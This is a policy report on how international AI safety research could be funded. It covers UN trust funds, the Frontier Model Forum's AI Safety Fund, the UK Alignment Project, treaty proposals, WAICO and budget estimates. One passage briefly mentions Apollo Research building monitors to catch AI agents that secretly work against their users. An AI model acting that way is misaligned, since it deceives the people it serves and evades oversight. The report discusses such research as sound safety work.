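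These funds are cheap to run. The agent has typically charged 1% of contributions, and the UN organisations have charged about 7% of a project's direct costs. From a $10 million contribution, the agent would receive $100,000 and the organisation about $650,000, leaving roughly $9.25 million for the project, less any secretariat costs. Together, these charges are slightly lower than the agency fees alone at the GEF-run fund the South Centre studied.

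The Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) describes a fund of this kind that opened in 2023. The five participating UN bodies are the technology office, UNDP, UN-Habitat, the UN Office for Project Services and the UN University. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, chairs the steering committee. His office manages or helps to lead several of the projects, so he has an interest in some of the committee's decisions.

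The fund divides its work into windows, each reserved for one theme. Four are active: AI governance, digital public infrastructure (such as national identity and payment systems), open-source software, and general digital cooperation. A fifth, for data governance, formally exists but has no active projects.

The AI window has paid mostly for diplomacy. It kept experts and officials in touch after the advisory body finished its work in September 2024, until the General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The fund believes this continuity mattered, though governments had already promised both in the Global Digital Compact and might well have created them anyway. The fund is now raising donations to help pay for the panel's work and for delegates from developing countries to travel to the Dialogue.

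By March 2026 twelve donors had committed $8.6 million in total. Guterres's target for the new fund is about 350 times that amount. Nine of the donors were governments: the Czech Republic, Finland, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. The other three were the Gates Foundation, the Omidyar Network and Co-Develop, a fund for digital infrastructure. The United States, China and the leading AI companies were not among the donors. The largest commitment was $2 million and the smallest was under $20,000. Donors made nearly all the commitments between November 2023 and October 2024.

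The Digital Cooperation Fund recently agreed to let universities, charities and think tanks join its projects. They must use their own resources, and they get no money from the UN bodies and no say in the fund's decisions. The Nairobi and Montreal researchers could therefore do much of the work on an AI testing project without being paid. Their best chance of being paid would be a contract from one of the five UN bodies, under that body's purchasing rules.

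The 2024 advisory body found that existing UN pooled funds do not always pay recipients outside the UN, have little AI expertise and struggle to attract private money. A year later, the Secretary-General's report repeated these criticisms but proposed another pooled fund. The proposal includes expert panels and new sources of income, which address the last two criticisms, but it does not commit the fund to paying recipients directly.

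### Asking companies for a share

The 2025 report's most ambitious idea for raising money is a voluntary contribution from large technology platforms, perhaps 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion of such transactions at the higher rate, or $30 trillion at the lower rate.

Both precedents the report offers for this plan are compulsory. Universal service funds, which subsidise phone lines in remote areas, generally charge every telecoms company in a country. Unitaid, a global health fund, gets money from a charge on airline tickets that countries such as France impose by law. Even so, that charge raised about $2.5 billion between 2006 and 2025, or roughly $130 million a year. The AI fund would ask companies for more than that total at the start, and they could refuse.

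The Cali Fund for biodiversity is a closer comparison, because it also uses a UN trust fund and relies on companies for money. Governments agreed on it at the 2024 biodiversity conference in Cali. Its money is meant to come from companies, such as makers of drugs, cosmetics and seeds, that profit from genetic data about plants, animals and microbes. Larger companies should pay 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue, and at least half of the money should support Indigenous peoples and local communities. UNDP's trust fund office holds the money.

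A drug maker with $10 billion in revenue would owe $10 million under the revenue formula, but it has little reason to pay unless its government legally requires it to. A company that contributes takes on a cost that its competitors avoid, and it may appear to admit that it owes something for data it used to get free. No company had paid into the Cali Fund when it opened in February 2025.

AI companies would also be tempted to wait for each other to contribute. They are fewer, which makes a joint agreement easier, and some of them already pay for safety research through an industry forum. But a company could stop its voluntary contributions, and would be most likely to do so after the fund paid for an evaluation that embarrassed it. A fund that relied on companies would be more secure if governments collected the money, whoever hosted the fund.

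### What the UN could offer a safety fund

Every state has a voice at the UN, and many states have no voice anywhere else that AI policy is made. Guterres said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue, in July 2026, had never taken part in a debate on AI. Interest has also grown quickly. AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly in September, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

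A UN fund could also reach countries that other schemes miss. In 2025 an AI summit in Rwanda announced a $60 billion fund for Africa, though the UN report warns that many such announcements don't identify the source of the money. Even if that fund covered all 54 African states, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might still get nothing. Every country will need trained evaluators, so this gap is a strong argument for having a UN fund pay for their training.

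Broad membership helps less with verification, which depends on the two states with the leading developers. President Trump told the General Assembly that his country would not accept a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day his science adviser warned the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not drift toward global governance. Washington might tolerate a grants programme, since it would not regulate anyone, but seems unlikely to fund one or to press American companies to open their systems to researchers chosen by the UN. China has been friendlier and has nominated a centre for the UN's network on AI training, now 27 centres, but it has made no public pledge to the fund either.

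Other governments that do want to spend on AI abroad have been setting up their own schemes. The United Arab Emirates announced a $1 billion initiative for Africa in November 2025. A year later it was using more than 10% of the money, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026). That is over $100 million, more than ten times what the Digital Cooperation Fund's twelve donors have promised in total. Part of the initiative works through Abu Dhabi's export-finance office, which lends to foreign governments that buy Emirati products, so the UAE chooses the projects and Emirati companies get the contracts. South Korea is planning a global AI hub with the development banks. These schemes give donors the control that Graham and Serdaru describe, without the need to negotiate for it.

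Staffing would also be hard. The UN's scientific panel could lend the fund credibility, but its 40 part-time members cannot review hundreds of technical proposals. A safety fund would need its own reviewers and a small staff who understood AI systems well enough to manage those reviewers. UN recruitment is slow, and its salaries are far below those at AI companies. A trust fund could contract outside experts instead, if its host's purchasing rules allowed it to do so quickly.

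The restriction on paying outsiders looks easier to fix. One participating UN organisation could act as a grants office, passing money to universities for a fee under terms the steering committee approved in advance. The founders would have to insist on this before the fund opened, since the organisations that receive the money under the usual arrangement would have little reason to change it later.

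In Bridgetown, Guterres gave governments a year to agree on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. If they do, they will need trained evaluators by the end of 2027, whether or not the $3 billion fund exists by then. The fastest way to start paying for them through the UN would be to open a safety window in the Digital Cooperation Fund, which already has an agent, a committee and agreements with five UN bodies. A few million dollars would be enough to train the first evaluators, and a permanent safety fund could take over the work later. Donors could write that handover into their first contributions to keep the temporary window from lasting as long as the Adaptation Fund's interim host.

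## AI safety research funds run by a company forum and a national institute

Two smaller funds already pay for AI safety research in several countries, while the UN's fund still awaits donors. AI companies and philanthropists started the AI Safety Fund in 2023, and the companies' association now runs it. The larger of the two, the Alignment Project, is run by a British government institute with backing from Canada, Australia, companies and philanthropies. Neither fund has a board on which states vote.

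### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, announced the AI Safety Fund on October 25, 2023. The Forum's four founding members (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four philanthropic donors promised more than $10 million. They chose an outside body, the Meridian Institute, to run the fund. The institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) describes a plan for Meridian to draw on the technical expertise of the Forum's members, so the companies had some part in the work from the beginning.

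Meridian announced the first round of grants in April 2024, six months after the launch. Twelve recipients shared $4 million. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, Meridian invited particular researchers instead of holding an open competition and promised to make the results public. Grantees could study only models that companies had already deployed, so they could not test whether a new model was safe to release.

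In late 2024 the fund opened calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 grantees, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who shared a little over $5.2 million. Apollo Research, for example, is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly work against their users, and the University of Illinois is measuring the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer.

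### When the host closed

The AI Safety Fund lost its host between its calls for proposals and its awards. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Forum took over. The Global Fund and Gavi, by contrast, chose to leave their hosts and had time to prepare. The AI Safety Fund seems to have had no board of its own that could look for a new host, so it passed to the association of its largest donors. A transition notice from the fund presented this as an advantage, citing the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers".

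The Frontier Model Forum's connection to AI companies also makes the fund's administration less independent. According to the Forum's *Annual Report*, the six members of its board are executives of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. When Meridian administered the fund, a company that disliked a proposal would have had to persuade an outside administrator to reject it, whereas the current administrator works for the companies. The December announcement describes the review as rigorous but doesn't name the reviewers or give a rule on conflicts of interest.

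The grants show no obvious favouritism. Several fund searches for dangerous abilities in AI models, and the findings could embarrass a developer. None of the 11 titles concerns checking whether a company's own safety claims are true, but the fund chose the topics while Meridian was still in charge. The remaining money will be a better test, because the Forum will choose both the topics and the recipients. It plans to spend this money on narrow projects aimed at "urgent bottlenecks". The Forum has called the fund a $12 million initiative, so at most about $2.8 million was left after the two rounds, before running costs.

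The founders of an international fund could avoid this outcome by naming a second host in the original contract, or by letting the donors and some independent members vote jointly on the successor. A small non-profit is much more likely to close than the World Bank.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute is part of a British ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project to fund research on alignment, meaning ways to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. The project started with £15 million, and new donors had raised the total to £27 million by February 2026. The institute's *The Alignment Project* lists 16 backers, including the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences. Neither the American nor the Chinese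 government is among them.

| | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | October 2023 | July 2025 |
| Host | Meridian Institute, then Frontier Model Forum | UK AI Security Institute |
| Size | $10–12 million | Over £27 million (about $36 million) |
| Grants | 23 in two rounds | More than 60 in one round |
| Average grant | About $400,000 | About £450,000 ($600,000) |
| Start-up time | 6 months | Just under 7 months |

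The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute's researchers judged short proposals on their relevance, feasibility, originality and practical use, and on whether the team could deliver. The 101 shortlisted applicants then had three or four weeks to improve their plans with help from a "research sponsor" at the institute. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the final versions, and a selection board made the decisions.

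This process suits a young field because an economist who has never worked on AI can bring a promising idea and get expert help before the final review. The winners include a group around the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour and are now applying that work to AI systems. But the institute's staff influence which ideas survive and how they develop, so the portfolio probably reflects their view of the problem.

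### Speed and control under a national host

The British government announced the first grants on February 20, 2026, less than seven months after the launch. That was three months later than the institute had planned, but faster than the Pandemic Fund, which took 13 months. The institute didn't have to negotiate board seats or voting rules with other states. It could also use a ministry's lawyers and payment system, and it had experience from earlier schemes. One of these, the Challenge Fund, offers up to £200,000 to researchers anywhere in the world, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* page.

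The other advantage is expertise. The institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it has priority access to leading models. A new international secretariat would need years to match that. The sponsors also subsidize the project by giving their time, much as WHO and UNICEF staff did for Gavi.

Partner states have little control over the programme as a whole. The standard contract that DSIT published for applicants makes payment conditional on British Treasury approval. It also shortens the notice for ending a grant without fault from three months to 30 working days. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, ministers promised a second round for summer 2026. The institute has since closed applications and now considers a similar programme unlikely this year,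 though it expects to offer other academic grants. The partners may have agreed to the change, but no published rule gave them a vote on it.

Partner states keep control of their own money. Canada offered up to C$1 million "specifically to support cutting-edge Canadian research" (Davidson 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*). The money went to four projects in Toronto and Alberta, which each receive C$165,000 for a year, with a possible second year (Brooks 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, runs them under its own programme. The British contract covers only projects the British ministry pays for, and other funders can set different terms.

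The Alignment Project is therefore closer to a shared application process than to a pooled fund. Canada did not have to pay for its own competition, and its money went to Canadian researchers. Earmarking on this scale makes it easy for a government to join because it gives up little. But a country with no money to contribute gets neither a reserved share nor a say in decisions.

National hosting also affects who will trust the results. Ministers said in the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the project united "like-minded partners" and would strengthen Britain's position in AI. A rival state would have reason to distrust a verification method from such a programme, though this matters little for a theorem that anyone can check.

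### Researchers instead of governments

Unlike the climate and health funds, the two AI funds pay laboratories, universities and small companies. Nobody represents these recipients the way Brazil and Egypt represented recipient countries on the ozone fund's first committee, and no formula reserves money for any country.

Paying researchers directly removes implementing agencies and their fees. The Alignment Project signs an agreement with the lead researcher's institution, which then pays any collaborators. The universities in Nairobi and Montreal could apply together without asking a development bank to sponsor them. But they would have to shrink their project, because the usual maximum grant is £1 million, about an eighth of the $10 million they want. They would also have to show that checking companies' test results counts as research on alignment or control.

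The payment rules would be another obstacle for Nairobi. The British ministry pays monthly, after the recipient has paid for the work, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A poorer university may not be able to hire anyone until the money arrives. The Alignment Project received applications from researchers in 42 countries and gave grants to researchers in eight. To support researchers in more countries, an international fund would need to pay in advance, at least for institutions without reserves.

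Experts struggle to rank research proposals. The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) cites research on grant review in which two reviewers of the same proposal agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. It also describes a European foundation that chooses by lottery among proposals above a quality threshold. Such a lottery might suit an international fund, because a state whose researchers lost could hardly accuse the board of favouring another state.

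### Companies that pay for research on their own products

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of the project's total funding, for research that bears directly on OpenAI's products. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence the selection process. The timing supports this, because experts had already reviewed the proposals when the contribution was announced, so the money paid for more projects from an existing list.

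The rules would allow a donor more influence in another round. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria. A company could use that right to support only research that poses no threat to it, without openly rejecting anything. Applicants could also tailor their proposals to what they think a donor would like. The founders of an international fund could exclude companies from scoring and require them to commit several years' money before the call opens.

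Some of the fund's advisers have ties to AI companies or to a grant recipient. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted, and Sydney Levine is a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that received one of the grants. The advisers guide the project's research focus, but the institute has not said that they choose grants. Its rules require it to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage. It could also publish who withdrew from which decision.

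The trade publication Capacity reported that some industry leaders had warned against relying too heavily on international technology giants, and quoted Mark Boost, head of the British cloud provider Civo. Civo competes with Amazon and Microsoft, which both back the project, but the concern is reasonable because Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI support both of the funds described here. A researcher who falls out with one of these companies can't easily avoid its influence by applying to the other fund.

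### Computing power, models and investment

AI researchers with enough money for salaries may still lack the computing power to run their experiments, so a safety fund may need to provide more than the cash a climate fund would give for a sea wall. The Alignment Project therefore offered up to £5 million in AWS computing credits, a third of its original budget. It can also supply credits for using AI models, and secure hardware for work that needs it.

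The Paris Peace Forum points out that models perform better on cybersecurity tests when the evaluator can spend more on computing, so a poorly equipped laboratory will underestimate what a model can do. If a model breaks into a test network only after 1,000 attempts, a team with only enough computing power for 100 may report that it is safe. A donor of computing credits could therefore weaken an evaluation by limiting them, even if it had no say over the grant.

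Access to the models is even harder to replace. Most independent researchers depend on access that developers can withdraw. The British institute's staff have priority access, but its grantees don't automatically share it. OpenAI acknowledges that companies have an advantage in research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power. It wants outside researchers to explore theories and ideas that companies might neglect. That work is useful, but it leaves most experiments on the newest models to the companies that build them. An international fund would need developers to promise access in writing for a fixed term, with no right to cancel because of an unwelcome result.

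The Alignment Project also introduces start-ups to private investors. Universities and non-profits receive grants, while companies may receive venture capital in exchange for shares. Venture capital could speed up the development of safety tools that developers will buy, but it suits independent evaluation less well, because an evaluator's investors would want it to stay on good terms with its customers.

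### Results that are too dangerous to publish

Research on AI risks sometimes produces material that would help an attacker. SecureBio, a grantee of the AI Safety Fund, wrote 322 questions that test whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can obtain them. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. When the Forum published its annual report, these were still awaiting a review of whether releasing them would be dangerous. The fund promised in 2024 that research outcomes would be public, but it has had to allow exceptions for material like this.

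The Forum has proposed three levels of disclosure for tests of biological risk, with some information made public, some shared only with trusted experts, and some kept private. The approach is sensible, but it reflects the thinking of the companies whose models are being tested. A company could withhold an embarrassing finding by calling it dangerous, and outsiders could not check the claim. Reviewers who work for neither the company nor the grantee could decide the level of disclosure instead.

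The Alignment Project has no single rule on publication. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) tells applicants that any restrictions will depend on the research project and its funder, and that private investors may have commercial concerns. Grantees own their inventions but must give the Alignment Project a free, worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. The British contract defines confidential information to include anything the parties develop during the funded work. Read literally, that covers the research results, though the ministry may never enforce it that way.

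Governments in an international fund would also have to agree on who counts as a trusted expert, whereas Britain can decide alone which foreign scientists may see a sensitive result from a project it pays for. If the United States and China were both members, each would want its own experts to see everything and might object to the other's experts doing the same. The founders could leave the most dangerous work to national institutes and have the fund pay for methods that everyone may inspect.

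### Who pays for public-interest research

The Paris Peace Forum estimates that philanthropies give about $200 million a year to research on AI safety and security, and a few dominate. Coefficient Giving, an American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, expected to spend about $40 million on a single call for technical research in 2025, slightly more than the total funding of the Alignment Project, which has 16 backers. Longview Philanthropy, based in Britain, directed over $50 million to reducing AI risks that year.

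The Paris Peace Forum says that roughly one dollar goes to philanthropic safety and security research for every $400 invested in making AI more capable. Its own figures suggest a wider gap of at least one to 1,000, since it puts investment in capabilities at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Neither ratio includes what governments and AI companies spend on safety.

Government funding is growing, but most of it pays for governments' own evaluators. Japan's AI safety institute commissions no outside research, and Germany's new AI security institute has not funded any so far. Canada is an exception, with a research programme of about C$27 million. In the United States, the National Science Foundation pays for university research, though its budget is under pressure. Most G7 members therefore base their policies on evidence that other countries produce and pay for.

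Depending on so few donors is risky for researchers. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, it took down a research fund it financed, which had committed about $30 million to AI safety projects in nine months. The fund's grantees suddenly lost their support. A pooled fund with many donors could keep a reserve to finish projects when a donor fails. The reserve would have to be in an account that the failed donor's creditors couldn't reach, which is a good reason to use an outside trustee even for a small fund.

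## Proposals for an AI treaty body with its own money

States have no vote on how the AI Safety Fund or the Alignment Project spends its money. A treaty body would give them one, and researchers have been proposing such bodies since 2023. Most of the proposals go into much more detail about which AI models governments should control than about who would pay. In 2026 China founded a treaty organisation for AI that will collect yearly dues, but neither the United States nor any EU country has joined it.

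### Laboratories, audits and risk thresholds

The proposal closest to a safety fund is the AI Safety Project. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a joint effort that would bring together leading researchers and engineers and give them computing power and access to advanced models. The paper compares the project with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. It leaves open whether such an institution should be new or grow out of an existing one.

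CERN's member governments pay according to national income, and each has one vote. At ITER, the European Union pays about 45% of the cost, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States pay about 9% each, mostly by supplying parts. ITER shows that the United States and China can fund the same treaty body. However, commercial fusion power was decades away when they signed up in 2006, so neither gave up much of a lead.

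Ho and colleagues worry that AI companies might not give the project adequate access to their models. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which gives this concern some credibility. They also question whether it is worth drawing safety researchers away from the companies that build the most advanced systems. A fund that paid researchers where they already work would not draw them away, but it might still lack adequate access to the models.

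The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention in 2024. Under this kind of treaty, states agree on general aims and regular meetings, then set specific duties in later agreements called protocols. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), CIGI's version would sort AI models by risk. Only an international joint laboratory could develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop those above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards existed.

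A framework convention is easier to sign because it requires little of governments at first, but they may need a second or third negotiation to agree on the money. For the ozone layer, governments agreed on a framework convention in 1985, the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and the Multilateral Fund in 1990.

CIGI has also proposed an interim institution, funded by philanthropies, that could start work before governments finish a treaty. Gavi's quick start with Gates Foundation money suggests this could work. But philanthropies would choose the first staff and projects, and governments that joined later might find both hard to change.

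Tolga Bilge's draft Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC) sets its limits by training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above 10²³ operations, and nobody could develop models above 2.5 × 10²⁵. The laboratory would also research alignment. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, used about three times the lower limit, so the laboratory would take over almost all development of large language models. Its budget would have to be closer to a leading AI company's than to a grants office's.

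Scholefield and her co-authors propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would leave AI development to companies. For models above a computing threshold, an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the models and of the developer's information security and management. The network could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. National institutes that governments already pay for would do most of the work, so this treaty might need the least new money. A shared fund could pay for institutes in countries that have none.

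The last two columns of this table are inferences from the institutions that each proposal copies or relies on.

| Proposal | What the body would do | Who would probably decide | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project | Bring together and equip safety researchers | Member states with equal votes, as at CERN | Member states, according to income |
| CIGI's framework convention | Set risk levels and run a joint laboratory | The treaty's parties | Philanthropies at first, then the parties |
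| TAISC | Run the only laboratory allowed to train large models | The treaty's parties | The treaty's parties |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Audit large models and pause dangerous projects | A network of national institutes | Each institute's own government |

Funding has received little attention in this field. Scholefield and colleagues' review has headings for risk thresholds, regulation, types of agreement and five related processes, such as auditing and verification, but none for funding. Curl (2024) complained in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* that proposals often neglect funding, even though some would need more than $100 billion.

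### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). 360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, South Africa, Kenya and Pakistan among the signatories. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). By mid-August, WAICO had 38 founding members.

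WAICO was still getting started at the end of the year. China became the first country to ratify its founding agreement when the Chinese legislature approved it on November 6, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month (Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*). Members had already met in Beijing for what Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* calls the organisation's first summit. Iran proposed a department of AI ethics there, which suggests that members were still deciding what the organisation should contain.

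Сытник describes the agreement's terms in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Each member has one vote on the council, which decides by consensus if it can and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. If all 38 members vote, a proposal needs 26 votes to pass, so 13 members can block it. The only other permanent body is a secretariat. The organisation deals only with civilian uses of AI, and members settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration.

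WAICO will collect yearly dues from its members. With the council's approval, it can also accept voluntary contributions from states, companies and individuals, and it can earn income from joint projects. The agreement doesn't limit how much one donor can give, require a public register of contributions or set up a separate procedure for conflicts of interest. It also doesn't create a permanent, independent scientific panel. Sytnik, who makes these criticisms, belongs to a Russian expert council on the BRICS group of countries and wants Russia to cooperate with WAICO, which makes the criticisms more convincing than they would be from a Western rival.

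Equal votes may not give members equal influence. If WAICO divided its dues by the UN scale of assessments, China would pay roughly three-quarters of them. China's share of the UN budget is 20%, while Russia and Brazil, the next-largest payers among the members, have shares of about 2% and 1.4%. The other members could outvote China on the council, but they would struggle to pay for anything China refused to support.

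WAICO also isn't a safety fund. Its aims include promoting safe and trustworthy AI, but the main functions listed in RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) are aligning technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in November that WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026). Its members could still use it to pay for safety work, such as training evaluators in Kenya and Indonesia.

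Before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, China's ambassador to the United States publicly called on the US to join Waico (UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*). Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* cites a Brussels news site's report that China made a similar offer to the European Commission. The EU already belongs to Pax Silica, a US-led alliance that aims to secure supply chains for chips and AI.

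Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. According to Сытник, Washington has drafted a warning that countries which join a competing Chinese system could lose their place in Pax Silica. If the United States carries out that threat, smaller countries may have to choose between a treaty organisation where they have a vote and an alliance that gives them access to chips.

### From first talks to a working fund

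Before a treaty-controlled fund can make a grant, governments usually have to negotiate a text, sign it, ratify it and wait for it to take effect. The parties then hold their first meeting, and the secretariat needs an agreement with the country where it will work. The high-seas treaty, one of the six that use the Global Environment Facility, has been through most of these steps. allAfrica's *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* describes what the treaty's parties still have to decide.

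| Step | What happens | High-seas treaty | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The UN General Assembly calls a negotiating conference | December 2017 | – |
| Adoption | Negotiators approve the final text | June 2023 | 5 years 6 months |
| Signature | Governments show that they intend to join | From September 2023 | 5 years 9 months |
| Ratification | Governments complete their national approvals | 60th in September 2025 | 7 years 9 months |
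| Entry into force | The treaty binds its parties | January 17, 2026 | 8 years 1 month |
| First meeting of the parties | The parties set up the secretariat and decide how to activate the funds | January 11–22, 2027 | 9 years 1 month |
| Host state agreement | The host country settles the secretariat's legal status | After the first meeting | Over 9 years |

Negotiation took more than half of this time, and an AI treaty with fewer articles might take less time to negotiate. The later steps are harder to shorten. If an AI treaty opened for signature in January 2027 and then moved at the same pace, its parties would first meet in about May 2030.

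The parties to the high-seas treaty still haven't chosen where to put its secretariat. Belgium, Chile and China have all offered to host it, and if the parties can't agree they will hold a secret ballot that requires a two-thirds majority. An AI treaty could save time by naming its host in the text, as WAICO's agreement does.

The treaty fixes one source of money in advance. Unless the parties decide otherwise, each developed country must pay into a special fund, on top of its contribution to the treaty's regular budget, an amount equal to half that contribution. A similar clause in an AI treaty would spare the founders a separate argument over each country's share, though the total would still depend on the budget the parties approved.

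A treaty with fewer members doesn't necessarily take effect sooner. The Intergovernmental Authority on Development, a group of countries in the Horn of Africa, adopted a new treaty a week before governments adopted the high-seas treaty. The group's treaty needed only five ratifications, but the group didn't announce its entry into force until November 16, 2026 (The Rio Times' *Horn of Africa Bloc Treaty Takes Effect*). The high-seas treaty collected 60 ratifications and took effect ten months earlier.

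WAICO went from proposal to signature in under a year, and China ratified it less than four months after that. It was probably easier to agree on because its main sponsor offered a headquarters and members don't have to open their AI companies to inspection. In the United States, by contrast, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, and Congress would have to approve the money separately.

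The founders of an AI treaty would also have to choose how many countries must ratify it before it takes effect, and which ones. With a low number, the treaty could start without either leading AI state. The Kyoto Protocol avoided a similar problem by requiring ratification by countries that produced at least 55% of developed countries' emissions. After the United States refused to ratify, the treaty could not take effect until Russia agreed in late 2004. An AI treaty that required ratification by countries with most of the world's computing power could let the United States block the fund's creation.

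### What the body would cost

Curl used the budgets of 20 international organisations to estimate what an AI organisation would cost each year, depending on its job. The ranges are wide because the organisations are so different. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate science, spends about $10 million a year, while the countries behind the International Space Station spend $3 billion.

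| Function | Estimated yearly cost (2024) |
|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5 million to $50 million |
| Coordinating policy | $50 million to $500 million |
| Enforcing standards | $50 million to $500 million |
| Managing systemic risks and crises | $100 million to $1 billion |
| Joint research | $1 billion to $10 billion |
| Sharing AI's benefits | $1 billion to $10 billion |

A fund that paid only for safety research would probably cost less than the joint research range suggests. Curl points out that such research often needs only enough computing power to test and adjust existing models, not to train new ones. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, was producing leading research while spending $30 million a year on computing.

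Spending on AI has risen steeply since Curl made these estimates. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent about $230 billion on capital investments in 2024, and early in 2026 they planned to spend more than $600 billion that year, much of it on AI data centres. If the cost of joint research rose in proportion, the range would now be about $2.6 billion to $26 billion. That is probably too high, because computing power has become cheaper. The ranges for consensus-building and policy coordination have probably changed less, since most of that money pays for staff and meetings.

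Curl doubts that more money would overcome governments' reluctance to let an international body set rules for AI, or make forecasts of AI's progress much more reliable.

Curl also offers five principles for raising the money. Dues should reflect what each member gains, as at the International Maritime Organization, where countries pay according to the size of their merchant fleets. For AI, members might pay according to the computing power on their territory. If the United States had 60% of the total, it would owe $300 million of a $500 million budget. That might be fair, but the fund would lose most of its income if the United States left.

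The organisation should be flexible with members that can't pay and penalise those that can pay but don't. During Greece's debt crisis, CERN suspended the country's fees instead of expelling it. The UN took away Lebanon's vote in 2023 because of unpaid dues. An AI body could cut off non-paying members' access to its computers or model evaluations, though this would have little effect on the United States or China, which have plenty of their own.

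Compulsory dues and earned income should cover an organisation's core work, so that it could continue if every voluntary donor left. WHO gets over 75% of its budget from voluntary contributions. Curl repeats some observers' suspicion that WHO was slow to declare Covid-19 an emergency because it feared losing China's money. This is hard to test, but The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) reported that China's voluntary donations were low in 2025. If they were also low in 2020, fear of losing them is a weak explanation.

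For earmarked contributions, Curl recommends rules that the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas proposed. Each project would need a minimum number of donors, no donor could supply more than a set share of a programme's budget, and the organisation would decide in advance which restrictions it accepts. For example, an AI safety fund might let a donor reserve money for verification but not for testing only its rivals' models.

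The fifth principle is that the organisation should earn some of its own income. Curl suggests charging about 45 companies $200,000 each for compulsory audits, which would raise $9 million a year. That could pay for a small secretariat but would cover less than 2% of a $500 million budget.

### Dividing a $500 million budget

A budget of $500 million a year would be at the top of Curl's range for enforcing standards and half the minimum for joint research. A treaty could divide the budget among its members by the UN scale of assessments, as the ozone fund's donors do. The scale for 2025 to 2027 assigns 22% to the United States and 20.004% to China. If either stayed out, the other members would have to pay its share, most simply by raising all their contributions in proportion.

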